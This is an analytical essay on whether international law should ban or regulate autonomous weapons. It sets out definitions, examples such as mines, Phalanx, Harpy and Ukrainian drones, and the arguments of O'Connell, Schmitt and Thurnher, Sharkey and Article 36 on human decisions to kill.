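# Banning autonomous weapons: the requirement of a human decision to kill, and the case for regulation instead

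## Autonomous weapons and the law that governs them

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Armed forces have used mines, a simple version, for more than a century, and navies have mounted more complex ones on warships for decades. Cheap cameras, small computers and image-recognition software now make it possible to build the same functions into a drone that one soldier can carry.

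Governments, lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether the law should forbid autonomous weapons, restrict them or leave them to the existing rules of war. The best-developed proposals for a ban are based on the requirement that a human being make the decision to kill. Mary Ellen O'Connell, an American professor of international law, wants a person to make that decision at or very near the moment of lethal impact. The British organisation Article 36 asks for "meaningful human control" over each use of force. Opponents of these proposals prefer rules fitted to particular weapons and uses.

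### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition depends on two functions, selecting a target and attacking it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, describes the sequence in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A person activates the weapon. Its sensors then measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape, weight or a radio signal, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a stored pattern, which the ICRC calls a target profile. The user does not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will set off the attack, or exactly when and where. Autonomous weapons do not need artificial intelligence, and some are very crude.

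The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), uses almost the same definition and explains what "selecting" means. An operator selects a target by picking out one particular formation of enemy tanks, but not by naming only a model of tank, because the weapon must then find and choose the individual vehicles.

In September 2026 the 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons, agreed on a similar description. It covers one or more weapons that can work together to identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, as the Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *ΟΗΕ* (2026). According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the talks stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The chair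 also said that, as in the US directive, the definition includes a system that chooses its own targets within a class.

A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. As the Turkish outlet Anews explains, the pilot can make all the decisions about targeting and force, even from thousands of kilometres away. The drone remains outside the definition if software steers it or holds it steady, because the ICRC excludes weapons that are autonomous only in functions such as navigation. The ICRC also excludes "decision support" software, which recommends targets to people who then order attacks by other means. Human Rights Watch, in *addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026), points to Israel's use of automated digital tools in Gaza, some of them built on AI.

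### Three positions for the human

In the first arrangement, a person approves each attack. The weapon may find, track and rank possible targets, but it engages only those an operator has selected. The US Department of Defense calls this a semi-autonomous weapon. In the second, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The department's directive calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and its designers must let the operator end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. In the third, nobody can step in after launch, because there is no communication link or nobody is watching. Military writers describe the three arrangements as having a human "in", "on" and "out of" the loop.

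A supervised weapon is still autonomous under these definitions, because the attack goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing. The ICRC finds that almost all autonomous weapons now in use are supervised by an operator who can intervene. It also finds that many are fixed in place and that most operate where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers, though mines are a major exception to these practices.

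### Five weapons

Arguments about autonomous weapons look very different depending on which weapon one has in mind. Five examples cover most of the range.

The anti-personnel mine, the oldest of these weapons, explodes when a person steps on it, touches it or comes near. Its target profile may be only a few kilograms of pressure, and the soldier who laid it may have left years before. The ICRC classes mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. States first tried to restrict them with a 1980 protocol, then with a stricter one in 1996 that called for fencing, monitoring and limits on how long a mine stays live. In 1997 a large majority of states banned anti-personnel mines, while mines designed for vehicles remained lawful. Russia and the United States never joined the 1997 treaty, and Russian forces have laid anti-personnel mines widely in Ukraine since 2022. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania,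 Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty.

Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun with its own radar, which the US Navy and others mount on warships as a last defence against incoming missiles. In *Banning Autonomous Killing*, O'Connell quotes a description of it as able to search, detect, track, engage and assess the kill on its own. A missile that skims the sea gives a crew only seconds to respond, so the crew switches on the automatic mode and supervises. The US Department of Defense exempts such weapons from its special high-level review if they are supervised, defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at objects. In January 2024 the American destroyer *Gravely* used its Phalanx to shoot down a cruise missile that Houthi forces had fired from Yemen. Guns of this type remain in service in 2026, though navies seldom publish details of individual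 engagements or say which mode a gun was in when it fired.

Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the 1980s, is a small winged drone with a warhead. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles there until it detects radar signals that match its stored profile, then dives on the source, destroying itself. No operator picks the individual radar. Several states, including China and India, have bought Harpy, but public evidence of recent use is fragmentary. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, Pakistan's army reported shooting down Harops, a related Israeli model that an operator can steer by camera.

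The fourth example is an attack drone that locks on to a target chosen by its operator and finishes the strike after losing its link. *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*, from the Vietnamese outlet VTC News, describes a flight by a Ukrainian quadcopter called Bumblebee. Near the village of Borysivka, Russian jamming had brought down two ordinary drones aimed at a group of warehouses where a Russian drone team seemed to be sheltering. On the third attempt, a navigator confirmed the target by comparing the camera image with a digital map, and the pilot locked it and handed control to the software. Bumblebee dived, lost all contact with its crew, corrected its course and exploded against an outer wall. It is unclear whether the blast hurt anyone. The manufacturer's documents record more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025.

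Lock-on guidance has since become common in Ukraine because it makes drones more likely to hit their targets. A report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, found that it raised hit rates from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. One maker sells the module for $50 to $100. Because a person has chosen the target, neither the ICRC nor the US directive counts a drone as autonomous just because it has this guidance, even though nobody can call it back in the last seconds.

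The fifth is a small drone that flies to an area, searches it for armed people and attacks those it finds. The public record on this type is thin. *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, an article from the Ukrainian outlet 24tv.ua, relays a developer's account of a single test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, about two years before the account appeared. Ten quadcopters flew to a set zone and attacked whatever their software found there, with no video feed and no link to their crews. Piloted drones that flew over afterwards found, in the developer's summary, a couple of soldiers and one truck. Nobody has released footage of the attacks. According to the same account, the test was never repeated, because Ukrainian rules require a human to make the final decision to strike.

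A Russian strike in July 2026 came close to the same type. According to *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* (International Business Times), operators sent a drone to the area around a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, where its software picked out the precise target, and three civilians died. Investigators found an Nvidia minicomputer in the wreckage and no communication antenna. They think the software was aiming at propane tanks, so the case shows a drone choosing an object rather than targeting people. Developers also train such software to recognise the category "person". A few months before the strike, the ICRC still described autonomous weapons as being used against objects and not people.

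### The law of war

Apart from the rules on mines, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general law of war applies to them as it does to any weapon. Lawyers also call it international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict. Its main sources are the Geneva Conventions of 1949, their Additional Protocols of 1977, and customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The law places its duties on people, for example on "those who plan or decide upon an attack" in Additional Protocol I.

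Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and nobody may attack a soldier who has surrendered or is defenceless because of wounds. Under Additional Protocol I, a person whose status is in doubt is presumed to be a civilian. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks, warships and military radars make that contribution by their nature. Other objects may qualify only temporarily, such as a hotel while troops are sleeping in it or a civilian lorry while it carries soldiers to the front.

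Proportionality forbids an attack expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that are excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker must make this comparison beforehand, based on what is reasonably foreseeable, and include indirect harm such as the effects of cutting a city's water supply. The law gives no figure for what is excessive.

The rules on precautions require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and to warn them where circumstances permit. After the order goes out, those in charge must still do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account.

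Military necessity limits force to what a legitimate military purpose requires, and it does not excuse breaches of the other rules. It adds little to those rules in a large battle, but ICRC guidance that O'Connell quotes gives it more weight where soldiers act against selected individuals in conditions that resemble police work. O'Connell herself argues that necessity first determines whether soldiers may kill enemy fighters without warning or must behave like police, and that the other targeting rules become relevant only after that.

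Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A modification that alters how the weapon works calls for another of these weapons reviews, and the ICRC extends this to changes that learning software makes in how a weapon selects or engages targets. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but its directive on autonomous weapons requires a legal review before a weapon that needs senior approval enters development, and another before the armed forces field it.

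Under the Martens clause, named after a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty rule applies. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can prohibit a weapon by itself or only guides the interpretation of other rules.

### Lethal force outside armed conflict

These rules apply only in armed conflict. Elsewhere, human rights law governs, and it is much stricter. Under the standard summarised in the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), officials may use force only when it is absolutely necessary, as a last resort and in proportion. O'Connell states a narrower rule for killing, under which police may use lethal force only to save a life immediately and may not kill bystanders. O'Connell therefore concludes that police cannot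 lawfully use bombs and missiles.

The law of war and human rights law differ in what makes a person a target. In war, soldiers may attack enemy combatants because of their status, even when they are asleep. A police officer needs a reason based on what the particular person is doing at the time. *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm 2017), a legal study from the Geneva Academy, contrasts targeting by category, which the law of war sometimes allows, with a duty to justify force against each individual, which leaves extremely little room for autonomous weapons. Human rights law continues to apply in wartime except where the law of war displaces it, so soldiers who police a checkpoint or an occupied town during an armed conflict may be bound by the stricter rule.

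### The CCW and its consensus rule

States adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1980 to prohibit or restrict conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its rules on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, are in separate protocols, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. CCW members began holding informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts in December 2016.

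The members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal that all the others support. Human Rights Watch counted 70 members, a majority, that favoured starting treaty negotiations in September 2026 (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines, according to the Reuters report *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. In November the members agreed only to continue the expert group's work through 2028. Campaigners most often name the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, as the alternative forum.

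### How the proposals arose, 2007–2013

The first warnings came from a few academics. In 2007 the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow published *Killer Robots*, an article on who could be responsible for a war crime committed by an autonomous weapon, and the British roboticist Noel Sharkey called in the press for international rules. In 2009 they founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosopher Peter Asaro. The subject reached the United Nations in 2010, when Philip Alston, the special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked governments to urgently consider how to make robotic technology support compliance with the law, as Brehm recounts. O'Connell began researching the question that year.

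Public campaigning followed in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report that called for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons. Some experts then expected such weapons within 20 to 30 years. A few days later the US Department of Defense issued the first version of its directive, whose definition most later texts follow. In April 2013 Human Rights Watch, Article 36 and other organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. That month Alston's successor, Christof Heyns, recommended a moratorium. According to O'Connell, he proposed that states not take the weapons beyond the design stage until a panel of experts had worked out an international policy. CCW members agreed to begin discussions in November 2013, according to the timeline in Peys (2025), *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

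## O'Connell's rule that a human decides close to the moment of killing

In *Banning Autonomous Killing* (2014), O'Connell proposes a treaty requiring a human to make any decision to use offensive lethal force "at or very near the time of the lethal impact". The treaty would cover attacks on both people and property, and would apply to some weapons already in service as well as future ones. She leaves its exact terms to negotiators and concentrates on why states should want it.

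### The argument in steps

The reasoning runs through several pages on the ethics and law of killing. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Killing is lawful only where it is necessary.
2. Whether a killing is necessary depends on the circumstances at the time.
3. Judging those circumstances takes a conscience, and whoever judges must be someone others can hold to account.
4. Only human beings have a conscience and can answer for what they do.
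5. A human being must therefore make the decision to kill, at or very near the time of impact.

The claim about necessity comes from the just war tradition. O'Connell traces today's law to Augustine and Thomas Aquinas, Christian thinkers who saw peace as normal and violence as an exception that needed a reason. She thinks the law on killing, in war as well as in peace, reflects the moral idea that taking a life may be justified to protect life.

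Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), two lawyers at the US Naval War College, disagree. In *Out of the Loop*, they describe military necessity as a principle behind the whole law of war, not a separate rule. They argue that more specific rules already put this principle into effect. An attack on an object must offer a military advantage, a strike that harms civilians and brings no advantage is disproportionate, and nobody may kill a soldier who has surrendered. They add that the ICRC guidance on which O'Connell relies is disputed, because its critics hold that an enemy fighter who wants to live can surrender.

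If they are right, a soldier who fires at an enemy must check that the person is a lawful target but need not ask whether killing them is necessary. Under the guidance, necessity carries little weight in large battles, so O'Connell's premise is strongest in occupied towns and in raids on selected individuals, and weakest at a front line, where jamming gives armies their best reason to want weapons that work without an operator.

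The law better supports the idea that circumstances at the time matter, because the definition of a military objective and the duty to call off an attack both depend on them. But lawyers judge an attack by what the attacker could reasonably expect when deciding on it. Schmitt and Thurnher describe a commander who reasonably expects five civilian deaths and unpredictably causes fifteen. The commander has not broken the proportionality rule if five deaths would not have been excessive. So "at the time" may mean the time of the decision, which can be hours before anyone dies. O'Connell needs it to mean the time of impact. She bases that reading on the history of the rules rather than the text of a treaty, because the rules developed when a decision to use a weapon and the resulting death were closer together.

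### What conscience adds

O'Connell concedes that computers may well learn to do what experienced battlefield lawyers do, and she compares doubts about this with the old belief that no computer could beat a person at chess. But conscience, common sense and intuition seem to her impossible to program, so her argument does not depend on machines misreading the law. A soldier with a legal right to kill still makes a moral choice, and she writes that conscience may, on rare occasions, require a person to defy the law.

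Conscience makes a practical difference when a person holds back from a killing that the law permits. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a clear shot at an enemy soldier who was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers, but did not fire. A machine that applied the law perfectly would have fired. But conscience does not reliably protect people. In the First World War, the poet Robert Graves saw a German soldier bathing and disliked the thought of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the soldier.

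An opponent can answer that commanders can build restraint into a weapon beforehand. Schmitt and Thurnher expect commanders to set stricter limits than the law demands, as they already do in the rules of engagement they give to troops. Such limits would cover situations a commander has thought of, such as a target that might be a child, but not a man holding up his trousers, unless someone had anticipated that case.

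O'Connell also says that even a computer with a perfect copy of a human conscience should not make the decision, because nobody could hold it accountable. In that case, the argument depends on whether the people behind the machine could be held accountable for the death instead, and no longer on conscience.

### Decisions made in advance

O'Connell's proposed rule limits the time between decision and death, which she calls "the critical issue", but not physical distance. A pilot who watches a target from another continent and fires a missile at it would satisfy the rule, while an engineer who wrote targeting software two years earlier would not. She expects most people to agree that a computer programmed months or years before an operation leaves no meaningful human involvement in the killing. As the gap grows, the person who decided can know less about who will be there at impact, and the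 killing becomes further removed from the person who should bear responsibility for it.

Schmitt and Thurnher hold that humans are always involved in the decision, because someone programs the weapon and a commander sends it to a particular place. The law calls for subjective judgements about how valuable a target is, how much civilian harm is too much and how much doubt should stop an attack. Schmitt and Thurnher do not expect machines to make such judgements in the foreseeable future, but they argue that people can make them in advance and turn them into numbers.

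In intense fighting, they say, it would generally be reasonable to accept one expected civilian death to destroy an enemy tank. The commander enters that figure as a ceiling, and the weapon does not attack if it predicts more harm from its sensor data. When the fighting dies down and destroying a tank matters less, the commander lowers the ceiling or does not use the weapon. The weapon's calculation determines only when it must hold fire or ask for guidance.

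O'Connell objects that they admit human input could come long before the killing but don't address what this implies. In her view, they assert without evidence that a legal system built around human involvement will keep working when people are far removed from the decision. She considers it irresponsible to base the rules for killing on that assertion.

Her criticism is only partly fair, because Schmitt and Thurnher do discuss delay and call time a particularly critical issue. They write that people operating a weapon can sometimes reconsider up to the moment of impact, whereas an autonomous weapon's settings usually become fixed at launch or when contact ends. The longer ago a person last programmed the weapon, the greater the risk of results the commander did not foresee, and the less reasonable the decision to use it. They note that studies of a district's "pattern of life" (who moves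 through it and when) go out of date as people change their habits. Commanders who know that jamming or deep water will cut off contact should treat the launch as their last chance to decide.

Both sides accept that delay matters. For Schmitt and Thurnher, it is one factor in whether a commander acted reasonably, along with the quality of the sensors and how fast the surroundings change. A ten-hour search over empty ocean could pass their test, while a ten-minute search over a market could fail it. O'Connell wants a limit that applies however good the forecast is. Schmitt and Thurnher's standard addresses the danger more directly, because the danger comes from change on the ground, which elapsed time measures only roughly. A fixed time limit would be easier for investigators to apply than a test of reasonableness, but O'Connell gives no number, so her rule lacks that advantage.

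O'Connell must also meet the burden of proof she places on her opponents. Mines are her best evidence, because the people who laid them could not know who would step on them years later, and the injuries to civilians helped bring about the 1997 ban. Defensive guns and interceptors support the other side. According to E-International Relations' *Effective, Deployable, Accountable* (2021), weapons such as Phalanx and Patriot have attacked targets without further human involvement for at least forty years and caused relatively little controversy, because they operate within strict limits and usually shoot at other munitions. Neither mines nor these defensive weapons are a good guide to a drone that searches a town for an hour.

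### Exceptions for targets and defensive weapons

O'Connell suggests that the nature of the target might indicate how much time to require, "more for a single enemy combatant, less for a squadron of attack drones". The sentence is ambiguous. If it refers to the longest gap allowed between decision and impact, a lone soldier would get less protection than a group of machines, which is contrary to the rule's purpose. It makes more sense if it refers to time to think, because killing a person calls for longer deliberation and a crew facing a swarm of drones must act quickly.

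O'Connell says defensive weapons could "arguably" be more automatic, and gives the example of Iron Dome, the Israeli system that intercepts rockets. She says even these weapons should operate only on the state's own territory or on the high seas. She does not explain this condition, but it would stop a state from placing an automatic weapon on a neighbour's land and calling it defensive.

Taken literally, the condition has awkward results. A Phalanx gun on a warship in open ocean would satisfy it, but a Patriot battery that the United States stations in an allied country would not, even if the host had asked for it. The US directive, by contrast, allows supervised defence of crewed bases wherever they are.

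O'Connell also leaves open what makes a weapon defensive. The Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, in which quadcopters with no link to their crews hunted soldiers, took place on Ukraine's own territory in a war of self-defence. If the purpose of the war counted, those drones could qualify for the exception. Her choice of Iron Dome suggests she means the weapon's function, in which case only interceptors and similar systems would qualify.

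### The interval in five cases

A rough calculation shows what the rule would cover. The interval between the last human decision and the impact is the time the weapon spends travelling plus the time it spends waiting or searching for a target:

interval = distance ÷ speed + waiting time

The figures below are round assumptions, except for the cruise missile's range, which comes from Schmitt and Thurnher's mention of an American model that could fly up to 2,000 miles (about 3,200 kilometres).

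| Weapon | Assumptions | Travel | Waiting | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided missile fired at a vehicle | 8 km at 300 metres per second | 27 seconds | none | 27 seconds |
| Intercontinental missile | 10,000 km at 20,000 km/h | 30 minutes | none | 30 minutes |
| Long-range cruise missile | 3,200 km at 800 km/h | 4 hours | none | 4 hours |
| Circling munition | 100 km at 200 km/h, then up to 2 hours over the area | 30 minutes | 0 to 2 hours | 30 minutes to 2.5 hours |
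| Anti-personnel mine | a person steps on it after 5 years | none | 5 years | 5 years |

The longest interval is nearly six million times the shortest. O'Connell's rule clearly forbids the mine, and she welcomes this. She hopes that a ban on autonomous killing would reinforce the treaty against anti-personnel mines and lead states outside it to consider themselves bound. She also accepts that the rule covers intercontinental missiles, which, as far as she knows, nobody can stop after launch. Because "many minutes" pass between the decision and the impact, states might have to refit these missiles with a way to abort the strike.

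O'Connell does not object to the timing when a pilot fires a missile at a target in view. If a delay of half a minute is acceptable and half an hour without any chance of recall is not, the limit lies somewhere between them. The cruise missile and the circling munition would then be unlawful unless a person could recall them. The Ukrainian Bumblebee drone, which lost contact only in its final dive on a target its crew had chosen, would be lawful.

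The total time between the human decision and the killing does not distinguish travel from waiting. Someone chose the cruise missile's target before its four-hour flight, but a circling munition such as Harpy finds its own target while it waits, so only Harpy counts as autonomous. A limit on the total time would forbid the cruise missile and might permit a drone that selected a person by itself five minutes after launch.

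Software on the Russian drone picked its target at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Schmitt and Thurnher could say that the drone's operators made their decision when they launched it and must answer for that decision. O'Connell would want to say that no human made the decision to kill. That would be true however short the flight was, so a time limit alone does not capture her objection. Her rule must also require that the person who decides choose the particular target. Her phrase "decision to kill" suggests this, but she measures the interval from the "deployment of force", which could mean the launch.

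A related difficulty arises if humans can abort the attack. If a crew could stop an intercontinental missile until one minute before impact, the gap between the last human choice and the deaths would shrink from thirty minutes to one, but that choice might be to do nothing. The crew would at least be reconsidering a target that someone had selected, whereas doing nothing would be the only human contribution to a particular attack by a supervised autonomous weapon. O'Connell does not settle whether that would satisfy the rule.

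O'Connell's proposal also leaves a gap in enforcement. She says the ban would focus on the type of computer program loaded on a weapon, which she admits may seem an intangible thing to prohibit. The same drone could be lawful with one program and unlawful with another, and its crew could switch between them in the field. She trusts that people's growing familiarity with computers will help states deal with this, but she proposes no method of inspection.

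### From a new norm to existing law

In the chapter, O'Connell presents her rule as one that states still have to create. She says existing law supports it only by "inference and analogy", and the core of the rule "will be a new one". She considered the idea prominent and a natural extension of arms control, but conditions in mid-2013 seemed unfavourable to her because states were buying drones and manufacturers wanted contracts. She rejected the objection that states cannot write a treaty about weapons not yet in use, since they had done so for blinding lasers. Schmitt and Thurnher consider that a weak precedent because lasers that dazzle people temporarily can generally serve the same military purpose, so armies gave up very little by accepting the ban.

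By 2023 O'Connell had taken a much stronger position. In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, she argues that the law already forbids these weapons, even without a treaty. She thinks an express ban would still be useful because it would educate engineers and the officials who buy their inventions.

O'Connell also changed which weapons she has in mind. In the chapter she uses the common definition of an autonomous weapon, and her proposed rule extends even to mines. In the essay the distinctive feature is artificial intelligence, specifically software that keeps learning and can override its programmers' restrictions. Neither Phalanx nor a mine fits that description, and a drone whose developers train its image-recognition software and then freeze it before use would not clearly fit either. The stronger legal claim therefore covers fewer kinds of weapons. O'Connell also puts less emphasis on timing,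 and now asks that a person be present when the decision to take a life is made, out of respect for the victim's dignity.

O'Connell bases the claim that such weapons are already unlawful on peremptory norms, which states cannot set aside even by agreement, such as the prohibitions of slavery and genocide. She includes among them the ban on using force between states and the basic principles of the law of war. She holds that these norms come from natural law, a moral order that people can discover by reason and that no government made. Treaties, custom and reinterpretation therefore cannot weaken them, and they apply to new technology too. She adds that weapons that learn are unpredictable and might even start a war unlawfully, but that solving these problems would not make them lawful, because human conscience would still be missing.

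Part of this has wide support even among lawyers who reject natural law. In 2022 the International Law Commission, the UN body that studies and codifies international law, included the prohibition of aggression and the basic rules of humanitarian law in its list of peremptory norms. Deriving a rule about autonomous weapons from those norms is harder. A commander cannot tell from an unchangeable ban on attacking civilians whether software may select an enemy tank. Schmitt and Thurnher accept the principles of distinction and proportionality and conclude that autonomous weapons are lawful in some circumstances and unlawful in others. Someone who starts from the value of human life could reach the same conclusion. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that if an autonomous weapon would harm fewer civilians than the alternatives, banning it would put more civilians at risk.

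O'Connell connects her rule to existing law through the duty of commanders to oversee military operations or face criminal liability. She derives this duty from the targeting rules of Additional Protocol I and from the customary rule that commanders answer for war crimes they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent. The duty requires supervision, but it does not obviously require a commander to make each decision to fire, since no commander approves every shot that an infantry platoon takes. O'Connell can reply that every soldier in the platoon is a human who decides. Her argument then depends again on the importance of a human conscience, and the duty of oversight adds little to it.

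### States' practice and the sources of law

Most international lawyers look for the law in what states have agreed to and done, which means treaties, custom (a general practice that states accept as law) and principles common to legal systems. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a norm is peremptory only if the international community of states as a whole accepts and recognises it as such.

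In *What Remains of Law Against War*, O'Connell (2025) rejects the theory behind this approach, legal positivism, which recognises only law that lawmakers have made. She argues that under positivism, serious and widespread breaches, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine, can make a law disappear. In an interview for the University of Notre Dame's *The law against war 'appears to be dead'*, she adds that the theory lets states with major militaries change the law through their own conduct.

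Positivists can explain how the ban on war survives many breaches without appealing to natural law. In its 1986 judgment on US actions against Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that a state confirms a rule when it breaks the rule but defends itself by claiming an exception. Governments that invade their neighbours nearly always claim self-defence or an invitation. This argument does not extend to a requirement of human decision, because states have never generally accepted one.

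The United States has explicitly declined to accept O'Connell's rule. In the chapter, O'Connell cites the Pentagon's directive as a sign that a norm against autonomous killing is developing, because the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. But in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the United States told the CCW expert group that this wording reflects a deliberate decision to permit weapons programmed to make "decisions" related to targeting.

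Other statements by governments are more sympathetic, but they stop short of her rule. In August 2018 the expert group adopted the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on lethal force, but the principle does not specify when a person must decide. *Filling the Empty Box*, a commentary published by the European Society of International Law, treats its adoption as evidence of growing attention to human control. In November 2025, according to Schwarz and Dorsey, 156 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on the "serious challenges and concerns" that autonomous weapons raise. A government can share those concerns without believing that the weapons are already illegal.

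Many governments want binding rules, but WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that the United States, Russia and Israel indicated in November 2026 that they would oppose them. The ICRC, in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), urged states to use that month's CCW conference to launch negotiations on a new protocol. Asking for a treaty does not prove that the conduct is lawful today, since states wrote the Genocide Convention of 1948 to confirm that genocide was already a crime. But the division among states shows that O'Connell's rule lacks the general acceptance the Vienna Convention requires. Her more cautious statement of 2014 therefore describes the law better, unless one accepts natural law as binding on states whatever they think.

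Her work in the following years is less clear about what she would permit. The Kroc Institute (2023), the peace research institute at Notre Dame where she is a member, announced early that year that she would call for a robust rule on meaningful human control at a summit in The Hague. She would also propose that all learning programs designed for weapons systems include only data on authentic law. The second proposal makes little sense if every learning weapon is already unlawful, unless she meant programs that only advise human operators. She then served on GC REAIM, a commission set up by the Dutch foreign ministry. Its report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), came out that September and is the joint work of a large group, so it is weak evidence of any one member's opinion.

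### Sharkey's conditions for control

For a practical standard, O'Connell turns in the 2023 essay to the roboticist Noel Sharkey. She lists four things that meaningful human control involves:

- full awareness of the context and situation of a specific attack;
- the ability to perceive unexpected changes in the circumstances;
- the power to suspend or abort the attack;
- time to deliberate on the significance of the attack.

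O'Connell believes this standard would satisfy the commander's duty of oversight and keep a person responsible for each attack. She concludes that human involvement at this level "amounts to a ban on autonomous systems".

Her list omits one of the five conditions that Sharkey (2018) gives in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, "active cognitive participation in the attack". The operator must be thinking about the attack and not merely going along with it. Sharkey regards two arrangements as potentially acceptable. In the better one, a human deliberates about a target before starting any attack. In the other, a program provides a list of targets and a human chooses from it, provided that the person has enough time and attention to consider the choice.

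Sharkey rejects arrangements in which a program selects the target and a human only approves it or has a short time to veto it, because people tend to accept what a computer suggests. An operator who glances at a screen and approves a strike five seconds before impact would meet O'Connell's 2014 requirement, because a human decided at almost the last moment, but would fail Sharkey's test. By adopting conditions from Sharkey, O'Connell moved from asking when a person decides to asking how well that person understands the attack, although she omitted the condition that most directly concerns that understanding.

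The conditions amount to a ban largely because of how an autonomous weapon is defined. Sharkey, speaking in Geneva for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018), remarked that one cannot talk about meaningful human control of autonomous weapons, because control would make them no longer autonomous. A strict reading of the conditions would also exclude weapons that nobody calls autonomous. No one can abort an artillery shell in flight, and many guided missiles need no further input once a pilot has fired them. These remain acceptable only if "the attack" means the whole operation, which a commander can halt between shots. On that reading, the commander of an autonomous drone swarm might claim to meet the same condition by recalling the drones that had not yet struck.

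## Article 36 and meaningful human control

The British organisation Article 36 also wants a person to judge each attack, but it is more concerned with what that person knows and can control than with the minutes before impact. It takes its name from the treaty article that requires states to review new weapons. It has no official part in those reviews and does not think they can settle the question of autonomous weapons. In *Article 36 reviews and addressing Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2016), the organisation counted fewer than thirty states known to have a review procedure, and none of them has to publish its findings. Reviewers also test a weapon only against existing rules, so they cannot assess whether it leaves a person enough control unless a rule sets how much is required.

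Richard Moyes, who wrote most of Article 36's position papers, told a UK parliamentary committee that he had once worked in landmine clearance. The organisation's campaign also started from mines. In March 2012 Bolton, Nash and Moyes argued in *Ban autonomous armed robots* that a mine and an armed robot do basically the same thing, because both respond with force to a signal, such as the pressure of a foot or a shape on an infrared sensor. They wanted a "red line" that ran from anti-vehicle mines to the most complex machines, though they admitted that missile defence might need separate thought.

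### Starting from the human

The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of a dispute over British policy. Ministers had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine paper described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports back, and called letting it fire by itself "only a small technical step". The ministry thought this would be legal if the system properly assessed the legal principles.

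Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out that the government's promise of "human control" was inconsistent with the doctrine. Somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, so the promise rules out nothing until the government explains what control involves. The organisation proposed "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with three minimum requirements: the people planning an attack must have enough information about the area, the target and the weapon's effects; a human must take a positive action to start the attack; and the planners must answer for the outcome.

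Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a memorandum for CCW delegates from November 2013, describes two extremes. The first is a machine that roams at will and kills people without reporting to anyone, which no government would defend. The second is a person who presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on, with no other information, and who is not in control either. Some human control is therefore necessary, and it has to be more than a human presence.

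Focusing on human control let states explain how they controlled the weapons they already had. Delegates disagreed about what future machines would be able to do, and Article 36 (2013) wanted to avoid debating hypothetical scenarios. The memorandum used the example of sensor-fused munitions such as the German SMArt 155, which search a set area for a heat signature like that of a combat vehicle's engine and strike the first object that matches. A tractor or a school bus might match too. The commander chooses the search area shortly before launch, and the munition soon detonates or disables itself. If the area is small, the commander can be expected to know whether a school bus is likely to be in it.

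### One judgement for each attack

The legal argument depends on the words "individual attacks", because the law of war requires people to judge each attack in the circumstances at the time. Moyes concludes in *Key elements of meaningful human control* (Article 36, 2016) that a weapon must not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. In Moyes's view, programming the judgement into the machine beforehand would abandon the case-by-case method on which the rules depend.

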